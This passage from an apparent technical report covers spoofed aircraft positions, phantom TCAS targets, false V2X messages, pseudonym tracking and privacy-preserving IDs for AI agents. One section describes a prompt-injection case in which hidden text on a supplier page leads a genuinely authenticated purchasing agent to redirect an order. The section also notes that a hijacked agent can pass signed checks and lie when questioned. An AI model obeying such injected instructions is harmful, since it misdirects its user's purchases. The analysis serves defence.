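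Aircraft broadcast these false positions publicly, so researchers can look for them. Felux and colleagues searched data from 1 January to 12 December 2024 for positions that jumped or implied impossible speeds or altitudes. The data came from the OpenSky Network, which collects ADS-B messages from more than 7,000 receivers run by enthusiasts and institutions. Because a single aircraft with such a track may have faulty equipment, they kept only false locations that several aircraft reported.

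The number of affected flights reached 1,000 to 1,500 a day around May 2024 and fell below 500 around September, mainly because spoofing decreased in the Middle East and over the Black Sea. The India-Pakistan border was another hotspot. PNT Labs' *GNSS Spoofing Detection in Aviation using ADS-B Data* (2026), a white paper from an Australian test laboratory, cites an industry count of 41,000 flights in July and August 2024, or 1,500 a day. That daily rate matches the OpenSky peak, but at that rate 41,000 flights would take only about four weeks, not two months.

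The same data can help find the transmitter. From late November 2024, aircraft over Poland, Finland, Lithuania and Belarus began to broadcast false positions in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic, and Felux and colleagues counted more than 3,000 such flights. They assumed that a single transmitter affects aircraft at similar heights from the same distance, so they fitted a circle to the last correct positions of aircraft flying between 35,000 and 40,000 feet. Its centre was in Kaliningrad and its radius was 220 km. The estimate is rough because they allowed up to five minutes between the last correct position and the first false one, and an airliner covers about 70 km in that time.

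Each ADS-B message also comes with the aircraft's own estimate of how good its position is. Jamming lowers this estimate, but spoofing often does not. *Track-Consistency-Based GNSS RFI Monitoring Using Crowdsourced ADS-B Sensor Networks* (Park, Lee and Son, 2026) measured how often the estimate fails, using 607 million reports from Northeast Asia between December 2025 and February 2026. For nearly five weeks of that period, an official notice warned pilots of unreliable GPS around Incheon in South Korea.

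During those weeks, 54,309 reports implied a speed above 650 metres per second, more than twice an airliner's. Errors in the receivers' clocks cause many such readings, since a wrong arrival time makes an aircraft on its normal track appear to move too fast. Park and colleagues therefore fitted a smooth curve through the reports neighbouring each suspect one, and kept the suspect report only if it lay far from both the curve and the previous report. Of the 3,065 reports that remained, more than 99% carried quality estimates that met the US legal minimum, so a receiver that relied on those estimates would have accepted nearly all of them.

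Grouping the 3,065 reports by place and time produced 250 clusters, each involving at least two aircraft. The method found no clusters in the four weeks before the notice and 19 in the four weeks after. An earlier method found 56, 47 and 30 clusters in the three periods, so it was probably picking up a lot of noise. But the notice only roughly indicates when interference happened, so the study cannot give a false alarm rate. *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026) describes a similar search of ships' position reports, which found recurring patterns in the Baltic but also flagged events near Amsterdam and Stockholm that may be data errors.

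A better check measures the aircraft's position without using its GPS. The company Aireon has ADS-B receivers on 66 satellites. When several of them pick up the same message, the differences in arrival time and frequency show where it came from. Aireon flags differences of more than about three nautical miles from the reported position. PNT Labs, using data that Aireon supplied, describes an aircraft that the check flagged in July 2025. It was over Myanmar, but its broadcast position was more than 3,000 miles away, in airspace that Australia controls.

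Smaller position errors can be more dangerous. In August 2024, the reported position of an aircraft landing at Lima shifted sideways until it lined up with a parallel runway that was not in use. Aireon's check flagged that approach too, but parallel runways are often less than a nautical mile apart, so a threshold of three nautical miles could miss a similar shift.

Searching for jumps shared by several aircraft also fails when an attacker targets only one aircraft and draws it slowly off course. Felux and colleagues say that the aircraft's own equipment would have to detect this. An independent position measurement could also detect it once the error was large enough.

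### The phantom aircraft near Washington

On 1 March 2025, about a month after the collision over the Potomac, crews approaching the same airport received collision alerts about an aircraft that nobody could find. Longo, Ratto and colleagues reconstructed the events from air traffic recordings and public ADS-B data in *Unknown Target* (NDSS security conference, February 2026). Over three hours, alerts reached ten aircraft. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, told eight of them to descend, and three broke off their landings. Crews must follow these instructions immediately, even if they conflict with a controller's.

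The alerts placed the intruder at a median distance of 0.2 nautical miles, or 370 metres. Visibility was good enough for landings by eye, but pilots told the controller they saw nothing, and the controller knew of no traffic there. The intruder's altitude was 2,300 feet in all but four of the 110 alert messages the aircraft broadcast.

TCAS calculates the distance to other aircraft from how long their transponders take to reply, so it does not depend on their ADS-B positions. To protect airliners from aircraft with older transponders, it also accepts replies that contain only an altitude. These replies have no address or error check, so nothing in them identifies the aircraft that sent them. TCAS measures the distance itself, but the measurement is correct only if the replying device follows the standard. All 110 alert messages listed the intruder as an aircraft with an older transponder.

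Circles drawn around the aircraft at the reported distances did not meet at one point, whereas they would have if the intruder had been a fixed object at those distances. Either something was following each jet in turn or the distances were false. Longo and colleagues thought it very unlikely that a drone could keep pace with airliners while holding one altitude, and concluded that a transmitter on the ground was probably responsible. They then confirmed in a shielded enclosure that a ground transmitter could produce a false target of this kind.

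A letter from members of a House committee in April 2025 supports this conclusion. They wrote that the FAA had analysed the radio signals and traced the interference to counter-drone equipment that the Secret Service was using near the approach path. Neither the FAA nor the NTSB had published an explanation when Longo and colleagues wrote their paper. If the committee members are right, a government device caused the interference, perhaps by accident, but the false alerts affected crews as an attack would have.

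Longo and colleagues used the aircraft's own alert messages, which were authentic but reported something false, to estimate the transmitter's location. When TCAS issues an instruction about an aircraft with an older transponder, the jet automatically broadcasts the intruder's distance, bearing and altitude. Their method starts with many guesses about the transmitter's location and gives less weight to those that fit each new alert badly. In simulations of the most plausible type of false signal, the median error was 855 metres. In the Washington case, alerts from two aircraft narrowed the search to 4.3 square kilometres within 40 minutes of the first alert. However, that area is a 33% confidence region, so by the method's own estimate the transmitter was more likely to be outside it.

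Longo and colleagues propose that aircraft broadcast the same details for every type of intruder, and for traffic alerts as well as instructions. The ADS-B standard has spare message types for this. The change would help investigators find a transmitter but would not stop the first false alert. Ending support for older transponders would not be enough either, because members of the same team had already produced false targets that imitated newer ones. Airliners would also lose collision warnings about real aircraft that still use the old equipment.

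Crews cannot dismiss an alert as false just because nothing else confirms it. The helicopter over the Potomac, for example, was real but hard to see against the city lights.

### Cars that lie with valid certificates

A dishonest driver, or someone who has tampered with a car's software, can sign false messages with the car's own certificates. *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (Yoshizawa, Singelée et al., 2022) cites a classification that separates defences that check the sender's record from those that check the data. A car can apply either kind alone or with help from others. Cars change certificates every few minutes to protect privacy, so a stranger's record is usually short and checks on the data matter more.

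Most of these checks test whether a real car could have sent the messages. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data*, Sedar and Kalalas (2026) tested a detector on five kinds of false report from VeReMi, a public dataset. The table gives the simplest check for each.

| False report | Simplest check |
|---|---|
| One position, repeated | The car reports a speed but does not move |
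| A random position each time | The car jumps further than any car could travel |
| A random speed each time | The speed does not match the distance covered |
| Correct data, sent late | The position lags behind the car that a camera shows |
| True position plus a fixed offset | The position does not match a map or a sensor reading |

The fixed offset is the hardest to catch. If a car adds 3.5 metres to every position, it appears to be in the next lane, but its speed, heading and path are still consistent. The receiving car needs other evidence, usually from its own cameras and radar. If a message reports a car 40 metres ahead on an open road and the radar detects nothing there, the message is probably false. But the sensors can't check a report of a car hidden behind a building, which is when drivers most need V2V. A carmaker can limit the harm by letting an unconfirmed message trigger a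 warning but not automatic braking.

Sedar and Kalalas also removed some data to imitate lost messages and faulty sensors. With 20% of the data missing at random, their detector judged 92% of records correctly when the false positions were random and 82% when the sender repeated one position. The detector did better than a standard machine-learning classifier in all their tests of naturally missing data, but it was "highly susceptible" to an attacker who hid small changes in the gaps.

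The 82% figure does not show how many honest cars the detector would accuse. The paper gives a second score for the same test, F1 = 0.88, which is defined as

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + errors)

where TP is the share of records that the detector correctly flagged as false. With errors at 0.18, TP comes to 0.66, so about two thirds or more of the records in that test were false. On a real road nearly every message is honest, and false alarms would matter much more.

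### One car posing as several

A car holds several valid pseudonym certificates so that it can change between them. If it uses many at once, it can invent a traffic jam and divert other drivers, which is a Sybil attack by an authorised sender. Khan, Utsho and Jahan (2026), in *A Robust Framework for Sybil Attack Detection in Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks*, look for it by comparing routes:

1. Each car records its satellite positions as it drives from one roadside unit to the next.
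2. The next unit checks that at least 90% of the positions lie on the road between the two units and that the car moved steadily towards it. It then signs the track.
3. A central server compares every pair of tracks. It uses the Fréchet distance, which is roughly the largest gap between two tracks when the server matches them point by point, in order, as closely as possible.
4. The server treats tracks that are unusually close together as one car and its phantoms.

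In simulated traffic on a map of Dhaka, the method detected 94% to 97% of false identities and their creators on busy roads, and up to 99% on quiet roads. It wrongly flagged 1% to 2% of honest cars on busy roads. An older scheme detected slightly more on busy roads but wrongly flagged 4% to 6% of honest cars.

Even a 1% false alarm rate is a problem if attacks are rare. In the simulation, between 10% and 20% of vehicles were malicious, and each invented up to ten others. Suppose instead that one identity in a thousand is false. Among 100,000 identities, a method that catches 95% of false ones would flag 95 of them along with 999 honest ones, so more than nine in ten flagged identities would be honest. The simulated cars also took random routes, while real cars follow one another in queues, which makes honest tracks more alike. The method also requires every car to give a central server its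 full route, which removes much of the privacy that changing certificates provides.

*Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) adds that phantom cars with believable motion could pass behaviour checks until nearby cars receive notice that the phantoms' certificates are no longer valid. A receiver can instead measure where the signal came from, which doesn't require judging the motion.

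### Locating a sender from arrival times

A radio signal travels about 300 metres in a microsecond. Suppose two roadside receivers, A and B, stand 600 metres apart on a straight road, and a message from a car between them reaches A one microsecond before B. The car is 300 metres closer to A than to B, so it is 150 metres from A and 450 metres from B. If the message gives a position 400 metres from A, it is false, because a signal sent from there would have reached B first, by about two thirds of a microsecond.

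The receivers need accurate clocks. An error of a hundredth of a microsecond between them shifts the calculated position by 1.5 metres, about the accuracy that NHTSA wanted for the messages themselves. Away from a straight road, one time difference only places the sender somewhere on a curve, so a third receiver is needed to give a second curve that crosses the first.

This method works well against a Sybil attack because all the phantoms' messages come from one transmitter, whatever positions they give. The main obstacle is equipment, since a car with one antenna can't do this alone and few roads have several synchronised receivers within range of each other.

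A single receiver can check a sender's claimed position against signal strength, as *Smart Car Privacy* (2025) describes in a survey of attacks. In open space, strength falls with the square of the distance, so a message from 20 metres away is 100 times stronger than one from 200 metres. A car looks suspicious if it claims to be 200 metres away but its signal is as strong as expected from 20 metres. But passing lorries, buildings and the sender's own power setting also change the strength, so signal strength is much weaker evidence than arrival times.

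### A hijacked agent with a genuine ID

Suppose the small firm's purchasing agent reads a supplier's web page containing hidden text that tells it to send the printer paper to a different address. This is prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions in text it should treat only as data. The agent places the order under its own ID, with a fresh signature and an amount within its limit. The order passes all the shop's checks because the agent is genuine.

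Otsuka and colleagues describe this as authenticating the container but not the content. A credential can establish which program is connected, but the program may act outside its mandate a moment later. This can also happen between systems inside a company, where an attacker's text can induce a properly authenticated agent to use its permissions on the wrong target.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends code and model signatures. These can expose an altered program or a substituted model, but they can't detect prompt injection, which changes neither. Run-time attestation, in which a trusted service inspects a running program and signs a statement about it, has the same limit.

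The state checks in Xu and colleagues' AgentDID system would not catch the hijacking either. A hijacked agent can still complete the small test task. In the conversation check, the agent sends a signed hash of the conversation to the other side, which compares it with its own hash. The hidden text on the supplier's page was never part of that conversation, so the hashes still match.

The security proof also has a gap here. It assumes that signing a hash that does not come from the agent's real context would require forging a signature, which would be infeasible for an outsider. But a hijacked agent has its own signing key, so it could sign whatever hash the other side expects. The experiments did not test whether the checks catch hijacked agents.

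An agent's signed description of itself does little to help detect false claims. Trustwave's analysis showed that a publisher can exaggerate in the description, and Otsuka and colleagues note that no third party vouches for it.

Behaviour monitoring looks at what an agent does. Comparing an agent with its past behaviour is hard because the same model can respond differently to the same input. A deployer can more easily set rules for particular actions, such as requiring approval for a new delivery address. The deployer can also see what the agent read before it acted, which the shop receiving the order cannot. This may be difficult if the agent uses outside tools, since each tool may keep its own log. In MCP, the protocol that connects agents to tools, a request also doesn't refer to the user's consent that justified it.

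The shop can get better evidence from the user through a channel that the agent does not control. In a standard called CIBA, the agent asks the user's login provider for permission, the provider sends a prompt to the user's phone, and the agent receives a token only if the user approves. The user could catch the changed address only if the prompt showed the address that the shop received, not the agent's description of the order. Otsuka and colleagues object that people cannot approve actions at the speed agents take them, which is a good reason to reserve approval for large or unusual orders.

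### Evidence that does not come from the sender

| Receiver and false message | Independent evidence | Where it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Controller: an aircraft's spoofed position | Radar, arrival times at several receivers, the tracks of other aircraft | Oceans and regions without receivers |
| Crew: a phantom aircraft | View from the cockpit, the controller's radar | Cloud or darkness, and any alert that leaves only seconds |
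| Driver: a false position or phantom car | Cameras, radar, maps, roadside receivers | Blind junctions and roads without equipment |
| Shop: an order from a hijacked agent | The customer's past orders, approval from the user | New customers, and users who do not answer |

A shop dealing with an AI agent usually has less evidence than a receiver of aircraft or vehicle messages. Anyone with the right equipment can measure a physical position, but the shop needs to know whether the agent is still following its user's instructions, and that depends on text the agent read elsewhere. Asking the agent is not enough, because a hijacked agent may give whatever answer the attacker wants.

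The shop also can't compare the message it received with what others received. OpenSky's volunteers could expose spoofing across whole regions because they all received the same public signals, but an agent deals with each site privately. If an attacker makes it place similar orders with twenty shops, each shop sees only one order, which looks normal.

A shop usually has more time than a pilot, who must respond to a TCAS instruction within seconds. The shop can hold a suspicious order for an hour while it contacts the customer. Shops could also pool their records to find agents that behave strangely across many sites, but the pooled records would show everywhere a customer's agent had been.

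## Preventing identifiers from becoming a tracking system

Aviation already has pooled records of this kind, although nobody set out to build them. Anyone can use them to see where a particular jet has been.

### How a safety signal became public

An aircraft normally keeps its address until its owner sells it, and anyone can use a US aircraft's address to look up the registered owner. *Flying in Private Mode*, by Michel and Strohmeier, describes how websites such as Flightradar24 and the OpenSky Network use volunteers' receivers to publish aircraft's identities and positions in real time. Some owners register their aircraft to a company, which hides their names but not their flights.

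The FAA has called this public access an "unintended consequence" of requiring ADS-B. *The Washington Post* used flight data to reconstruct the 150,000 miles that Elon Musk's jet flew in 2018, and did the same for a jet belonging to Jeff Bezos, the newspaper's owner, according to Aviation Today's *FAA Privacy ICAO Program Gains Foothold, But Extent Limited Thus Far*.

Aircraft owners worry that flight records could endanger them or let competitors work out a business deal from a trip. AVweb's *FAA Announces More Privacy For Aircraft Operators* quotes Heidi Williams of the National Business Aviation Association, who says some operators have "a legitimate security need" for privacy. But reporters and the public can use the same records to check what powerful people and government agencies do with their aircraft.

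The FAA's older remedy, Limiting Aircraft Data Displayed, asks websites that use the agency's data to hide the aircraft on a list. OpenSky does not take part, so it still shows any listed aircraft that its volunteers' receivers pick up. Michel and Strohmeier point out that the list may even make matters worse, because anyone who compares OpenSky with Flightradar24, which does take part, can see which aircraft are hidden and therefore which owners want privacy.

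### Temporary addresses for private jets

In 2020 the FAA began issuing temporary aircraft addresses that do not appear in the public register, under its Privacy ICAO Address programme. It did so partly because aviation groups had cited the lack of privacy as a reason not to install ADS-B. The agency still knows which aircraft has which address and can tell the military or the police.

Under the procedure in FAA's *ADS-B Privacy*, the owner applies, waits up to ten business days for a temporary address, programs it into the transponder and then has 30 days to fly with it and show that it works. The owner can ask for another after 20 days. An aircraft may have only one temporary address at a time and may not change it in flight. The interval between addresses was originally 60 days. AIN's *FAA Updates ADS-B Privacy ICAO Address Program* (2024) reports that the FAA introduced the 20-day interval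 and exempted participants' details from freedom of information requests.

An aircraft has to change its address on the ground at some airport, which can let an observer link the old address to the new one. If a jet lands as address A and a jet takes off the next day as address B, they are the same jet unless another enrolled aircraft was there. If two enrolled aircraft are there and both change address, the observer has to guess. If this happened at every change, the observer would have a 1/8 chance of following the right aircraft through three changes, but few owners can count on another enrolled aircraft being at a small airport. Aircraft that fly regular routes are also easier to follow.

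Foreign trips also undo the protection. The temporary address is valid only in US-managed airspace, so a jet leaving New York for London has to switch back to its registered address. Anyone who links that departure to the jet's arrival in New York under the temporary address can then identify the jet on all its earlier flights under that address.

Michel and Strohmeier tested the programme on public data from January to May 2020 and identified 14 enrolled aircraft. They then simulated a fleet of 100 enrolled aircraft and found that an observer could still follow 69.2% of them, on average, after 100 days. They suggested either giving aircraft a new address for every flight or changing all aircraft's addresses at the same time. In simulation, one remedy reduced the share that could be followed to 44.0% after 100 days, and the other reduced it to 0.89% after 42 days. Both would be hard to combine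 with the present paperwork, and a new address for every flight would require the FAA to issue addresses in batches.

Flying's opinion piece *Thoughts on FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 and Data Privacy* argues that temporary addresses hinder the police. It describes an agency that failed to identify an aircraft because the agency had never heard of the temporary-address programme. This is a good reason to give police forces a quick way to ask the FAA, but a weak reason to show everyone the owner's name.

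### Landing fees and other unplanned uses

Airports can also use ADS-B to bill for landings. A receiver records each aircraft that lands, and the airport looks up whom to charge in the register. In June 2026, Todd Hauptli of the American Association of Airport Executives told senators that this helps airports collect fees that pilots already owe, and that the money supports safety projects. Ryan (2026) reports in *Airports Object To ADS-B Landing Fee Limits In Safety Bill* that he also criticised pilots who had threatened to turn off ADS-B to avoid paying.

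The best argument against using transmitter signals to bill pilots is that it gives them a reason to switch the transmitters off. A pilot who does so saves a small fee but deprives everyone nearby of a warning that the aircraft is there.

Section 105 of the House's ALERT Act would stop public bodies and companies from using ADS-B data to raise revenue from aircraft owners who have not consented. Airports could still charge landing fees, but they would have to identify the aircraft some other way. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said that ADS-B "was intended to be a safety and situational awareness tool", and the main association of private pilots supports the restriction. Montana, Florida and Louisiana already have their own restrictions.

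Consumer Action for a Strong Economy wants Congress to drop the section, which the group's chairman calls "a tax break for the jet-set". The group fears that states and cities would find it harder to collect aircraft taxes, although the Congressional Budget Office expects the losses to be small. Ryan (2026), in *Consumer Group Targets ADS-B Billing Restriction in ALERT Act*, also describes a poll the group commissioned, in which 36% of likely voters initially supported the section and 25% opposed it. After reading arguments for and against, 28% supported it and 49% opposed it. Most people had probably never thought about the question, so the result depends heavily on how the pollster presented the arguments.

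The section would also generally prevent officials from opening a civil investigation based only on ADS-B data. This would protect pilots from automated enforcement but make the signal less useful for tracing responsibility. The Senate's bill had no such section, so whether this one becomes law depends on the pending text of the December compromise.

### The military's reasons for silence

Armed forces have an operational reason not to broadcast, because an adversary with a cheap receiver could learn when aircraft leave a base, where they train and which routes they use to carry senior officials. Michel and Strohmeier note that military and government bodies have raised serious concerns about automated tracking. A temporary address would help only a little, because a helicopter that takes off from a military airfield is easy to recognise whatever its address.

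An aircraft that does not broadcast its position puts other pilots at risk. Radar made up for the Black Hawk's missing signal near Washington, but at low altitude beyond radar coverage, a cockpit display would not show such an aircraft at all. An exemption for particular missions is therefore much easier to defend than one for every routine flight. The December compromise would narrow the existing exemption.

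### Twenty certificates a week

Carmakers expected the tracking problem and designed against it. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes SCMS, the US design for issuing and revoking pseudonym certificates. A car gets at least 20 certificates valid for the same week, then another 20 for the next week, and can store one to three years' supply. It switches certificates about every five minutes.

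An earlier trial gave each certificate its own five-minute period, which comes to 105,120 certificates a year for each car. More than 95% of them would go unused because most cars are parked most of the day. Storing three years' supply in every car would have been too expensive.

The size of the weekly batch is a compromise between privacy and limiting impersonation. If a car changes certificates every five minutes, twenty certificates cover 100 minutes of driving. A car driven for an hour a day is on the road for 420 minutes a week, so it uses each certificate about four times. An observer who hears the same certificate outside a house on Monday and outside a clinic on Thursday can connect the two, but loses the link when the next week's batch begins. A larger batch would give more privacy, but would let a hacked car pose as more vehicles at once.

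### Dividing the issuer's knowledge

If one organisation issued all the certificates, its staff could track every car. SCMS divides the work as follows:

1. The car sends one request to a registration authority. A proxy on the way removes the network address, which might show where the car is.
2. The registration authority checks that the car is entitled to certificates. It expands the request into many public keys, shuffles them with other cars' keys and sends them on one at a time.
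3. A second authority, which issues the certificates, adds a random amount to each key. It then signs the certificate and encrypts it so that only the car can read it.
4. The registration authority passes the encrypted certificates back to the car.

The registration authority knows which car the certificates are for but cannot see them, while the issuing authority can see the certificates but doesn't know which car they belong to. Two linkage authorities each supply part of a value needed to revoke the certificates later.

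Let G be a fixed point on an elliptic curve, a type of curve on which it is easy to multiply G by a number but practically impossible to recover the number from the result. As an example with small numbers, suppose the car picks the secret 5 and sends 5G, together with a rule for generating further numbers. If the rule gives 7, the registration authority calculates 5G + 7G = 12G without learning the 5. The issuing authority picks 4 at random, puts 16G in the certificate and sends the 4 to the car in the encrypted package. Only the car can add 5 + 7 + 4 to get the private key, 16. Real keys have about 77 digits, so the registration authority cannot find the certificate by trying every possible random number.

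Under this arrangement, two organisations would have to cooperate to track a car through its certificates. The mathematics does not prevent such cooperation, so the protection also depends on the organisations having separate owners and on the law.

### Joining the old pseudonym to the new one

Changing certificates does not hide a car's movement. A car travelling at 30 metres a second and sending ten messages a second moves 3 metres between messages. Suppose it signs with certificate A at 0, 3 and 6 metres and with certificate B at 9 metres, in the same lane and at the same speed. A car two seconds behind would be 60 metres away. Hard braking at 8 metres per second squared would shift the expected position by only 4 centimetres in a tenth of a second, so an observer who hears both messages can be almost certain that A and B belong to the same car.

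In *Privacy in Inter-Vehicular Networks* (2010), Wiedersheim, Ma and colleagues tested whether an observer who hears every message could track cars that change pseudonyms. They simulated traffic on one square kilometre of a Boston street map. A program predicted each car's next position from its earlier ones and matched it to the closest new message, keeping the most probable combination overall. Even when cars used a new pseudonym for every message, the program followed the average car for about 800 of the 1,000 simulated seconds, or about 700 in heavier traffic. When cars kept each pseudonym for four seconds or more, it followed them for almost the whole time.

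Tracking was also easier when few cars had radios, because their paths rarely crossed. With 10% or 20% of cars equipped, the program followed the average equipped car for more than 900 seconds. Early buyers would therefore get the least privacy and the fewest warnings.

Random position errors of one or two metres sharply reduced tracking but also removed the lane-level accuracy that warnings need. Ordinary satellite errors offer little protection because they usually drift slowly and leave the distance between successive positions almost unchanged.

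### What silence and simultaneous changes gain

A car can make the link harder to find by staying silent for a few seconds while it changes. If drivers speed up or brake at up to 3 metres per second squared, then after t seconds a car is within 1.5t² metres of where its earlier speed would have taken it. Two cars in the same lane become hard to tell apart once their possible positions overlap, which happens when

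3t² ≥ g

where g is the gap between them. At a gap of 60 metres this takes about 4.5 seconds, and at 10 metres it takes 1.8.

Those times are a safety problem. *Connected Vehicles* (Petit, Broekhuis and colleagues) cites a study in which silences of more than two seconds strongly affected a system for preventing collisions at intersections. When the researchers used an adaptive strategy to decide whether a car could change its pseudonym, it allowed only about 10% of the changes that needed a silence longer than two seconds. A silence short enough to be safe therefore hides very little on a fast, open road. It can work in dense city traffic, but drivers most need collision warnings at junctions, where paths mix best.

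Neighbouring cars should change pseudonyms during the same silence. If only one of four cars returns with a new pseudonym, an observer can identify it by elimination. If all four change and the observer cannot separate them by position or size, the chance of a correct guess is one in four, and after two such changes it is one in sixteen. But nearby drivers would then receive no messages from any of the four cars during the silence.

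Simultaneous changes without silence achieve much less. In the Boston simulation, every car changed pseudonyms with every message, and the observer could still follow most cars. *Cooperative Location Privacy in Vehicular Networks* (2020) examined mix-zones, areas where cars change pseudonyms unobserved. Eavesdroppers still linked 68% of successive pseudonyms. Decoy messages from nonexistent cars made linking much harder, and with the most decoys it rarely succeeded. But to avoid false warnings to drivers, genuine receivers must be able to recognise the decoys, and eavesdroppers must not be able to.

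### How many receivers an observer needs

5GAA, the industry association, does not model an observer who hears everything, because it considers a network that could do this unrealistic. It also assumes that only the police will be legally allowed to listen this way. The experiments with fewer receivers are therefore a fairer test.

Petit and colleagues carried out a live tracking experiment on the University of Twente campus in the Netherlands. They put a transmitter in a security guard's car for 16 days and placed receivers near two junctions. The car made 411 trips and sent 2.7 million messages, of which the receivers picked up only 2.5%. This was enough to tell whether the car was in the residential or the university part of the campus 78% of the time, and which road it was on 40% of the time. From the car's own log, the team calculated that eight well-placed receivers would give the right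 road 90% of the time.

The experiment showed how few receivers an observer needs to track a car, but it did not test pseudonyms because the car never changed its identifier. In the team's separate model of pseudonyms, a change every five minutes raised the number of receivers needed for the same level of tracking from 8 to 12. The model assumed that three other cars always changed their pseudonyms at the same moment and that the observer could not tell the four apart, so it probably overstates how much pseudonyms protect against tracking.

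In *How well can your car be tracked* (2021), Escher, Sontowski and colleagues simulated a day's traffic in Luxembourg under a proposed European schedule for changing pseudonyms. A car changes its pseudonym at the start of a trip, again after 800 to 1,500 metres, and then at longer, partly random intervals. The simulated observer listened at 50, 100 or 200 junctions and learned the usual travel times between them.

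The observer followed more than 80% of the cars it saw from the first sighting to the last. That figure includes many cars that it saw under only one pseudonym or that changed pseudonyms within its radio range, so it did not have to infer a change it had missed. Excluding those cars, the published counts give a success rate between 68% and 72%.

| Experiment | Area | Receivers | Identifier | Result |
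|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiedersheim and colleagues, simulation | 1 km² of Boston | Complete coverage | New for every message | Average car followed for 700 to 800 of 1,000 seconds |
| Petit and colleagues, real car | 1.75 km² campus | 2 | Never changed | Right zone 78% of the time, right road 40% |
| Petit and colleagues, calculated from the car's log | Same campus | 8 | Never changed | Right road 90% of the time |
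| Escher and colleagues, simulation | 156 km² of Luxembourg | 50 to 200 junctions | European schedule | 68% to 72% of cars with a hidden change followed throughout |

Much of the observer's success in Luxembourg came from two fields in the message, the car's length and width. With 200 junctions and only positions and times to go on, 12% of the observer's matches were correct. Adding length and width to the nearest 10 centimetres raised this to 71%. About 99 cars in the country had a combination of length and width that no other car shared. Broad size classes, coarser than the 0.2-metre steps that NHTSA considered, would therefore give drivers a lot of privacy with little downside.

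5GAA's assumption also looks optimistic given the price of the equipment. Petit and colleagues estimated that covering every junction in Enschede, a city of 143 square kilometres, would take 1,716 receivers at €500 each, or €858,000. Covering 8 of every 21 junctions with €50 receivers would cost about €32,700. A city that already has radios in its traffic lights would need no new equipment. Still, a stranger with one receiver learns much less from changing certificates than from a permanent number, and Brecht and colleagues said they aimed only to avoid adding to the tracking risks that drivers already face.

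### What a stable agent ID could reveal

An AI agent has no speed or heading, so an observer cannot link two of its IDs by predicting its path. But if the agent uses the same ID everywhere, two services can match their records by searching for it.

Flanagan (2026) warns in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that identifiers for AI agents could become a tracking system, because an agent's requests can show what somebody is trying to achieve and under what constraints, as well as which sites they visited. For example, a person might ask an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out.

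Suppose that person's agent presents the ID "tripmate-3:8f41c2" to four services.

| Service | What the agent asks for | What the service could infer alone |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | Cheapest flight to Leeds on Thursday, with room for breathing equipment | A lung condition and a tight budget |
| Job site | Confirmation of an interview in Leeds on Thursday | A job search |
| Pharmacy | Repeat prescription before Thursday | The treatment |
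| Letting agency | Flats in Leeds for up to £900 a month | The rent this person can afford |

Each service needs only its own row. Anyone who has all four rows knows that a person with a lung condition plans to leave their job and move to Leeds, and how much they can pay. If one of the services also has the person's name, the combined record can be tied to that name.

Services can already match customers by email address or payment card, and Flanagan acknowledges that trackers and data brokers have done so for years. A shared agent ID would make these matches more reliable and extend them to visits where the user had not logged in, or had used a separate email address to keep two parts of their life apart.

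A single shop can learn a lot from a stable ID too. Suppose it knows the most the agent will pay for a chair is between £70 and £102. If it quotes the middle of the range on each visit, the agent's answer halves the range, so after five visits the shop knows the limit to within a pound. If the agent had a new ID each time, the shop would find it harder to link the answers.

### Changing an agent's ID

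Changing IDs should protect agents better than it protects cars, because nothing physical connects one visit to the next. But the content of the requests can still link visits, for example when an agent gives the same delivery address under two IDs.

Less obvious details can combine to identify a user, as a car's length and width can help identify a car. Suppose a million people use an agent product, and each request reveals a language that one user in 20 shares, a city that one in 500 shares and a software version that one in 100 shares. If these are independent, the combination fits about one person. A service rarely needs the exact version, so the deployer could send a less specific one and keep the details in its own records.

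The links between instances that Chan and colleagues propose for tracing faults could also be used for tracking. If a reopened chat gets a new ID that points publicly to the old one, any service can connect the two. The deployer can instead keep the links private and consult them when somebody complains. The whole record would still be in one place, but a deployer that runs the agent on its own servers can usually see the conversations already, so dividing the issuer as SCMS does would add little privacy.

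Division is more useful for agents that people run on their own computers. An outside body that issues their IDs may know the user's phone number or bank account, but it does not need to know which sites the agent visits. It won't learn this as long as the sites can check an ID without contacting it. Agents can also present a different ID to each service, or prove that they are authorised without any lasting ID, using methods the next section explains.

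A forum can block a spamming agent using an ID that stays the same on that forum, even if other sites, such as a pharmacy, wouldn't recognise it. Companies that detect fraud across many sites have a better case for a shared ID, at least for payments, but they could ask for it only when an agent makes a payment.

Commercial pressure will probably favor tracking. Flanagan notes that agents threaten some existing business models when they compare prices and buy without anyone seeing an advertisement. Sites might use IDs to charge such agents more, or to sell records of what they were looking for, which would give users the same reason to drop the ID as pilots have to switch off ADS-B. The US dispute over landing fees reached Congress years after the broadcast became compulsory, when airports were already using the data. A ban on pricing or advertising based on agent IDs would be easier to agree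 on before any service depends on the income.

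## Proving a property without revealing an identity

A shop that receives an order from an AI agent rarely needs to know which agent sent it. It may need to know that an insurer covers the agent's mistakes, that the agent is authorized to spend the money, or that a firm is accountable for it. The agent can prove these facts with a credential, which is a list of facts signed by an authority the shop trusts. But an ordinary signature covers the whole text, and the check fails if any line is left out, so the agent has to show the shop the entire credential to prove any one fact in it.

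Selective disclosure means proving one attribute from a credential while withholding the rest. Suppose the small firm's purchasing agent holds a credential from its insurer with five attributes:

| Attribute | Value |
|---|---|
| Responsible party | Harlow Interiors Ltd |
| Insured for | £5,000 |
| Activity | Buying |
| Spending limit | £400 |
| Instance | 8f41c2 |

The shop needs proof only of the insurance cover. Two methods let the agent prove just that, and they differ mainly in how easily two shops can tell that they dealt with the same agent.

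### Salted hashes

The simpler method is SD-JWT, which became a proposed internet standard in November 2025. The specification is Fett, Yasuda and Campbell's *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*, and the method works as follows:

1. For each attribute, the insurer picks a long random value, the salt. It then computes a hash of the salt, the attribute's name and its value together.
2. The insurer shuffles the five hashes and signs the list. It gives the agent the signed list, the attributes and the salts.
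3. The agent sends the shop the signed list, the text "insured for £5,000" and the salt for that attribute.
4. The shop checks the insurer's signature, recomputes the hash and confirms that it is on the list.

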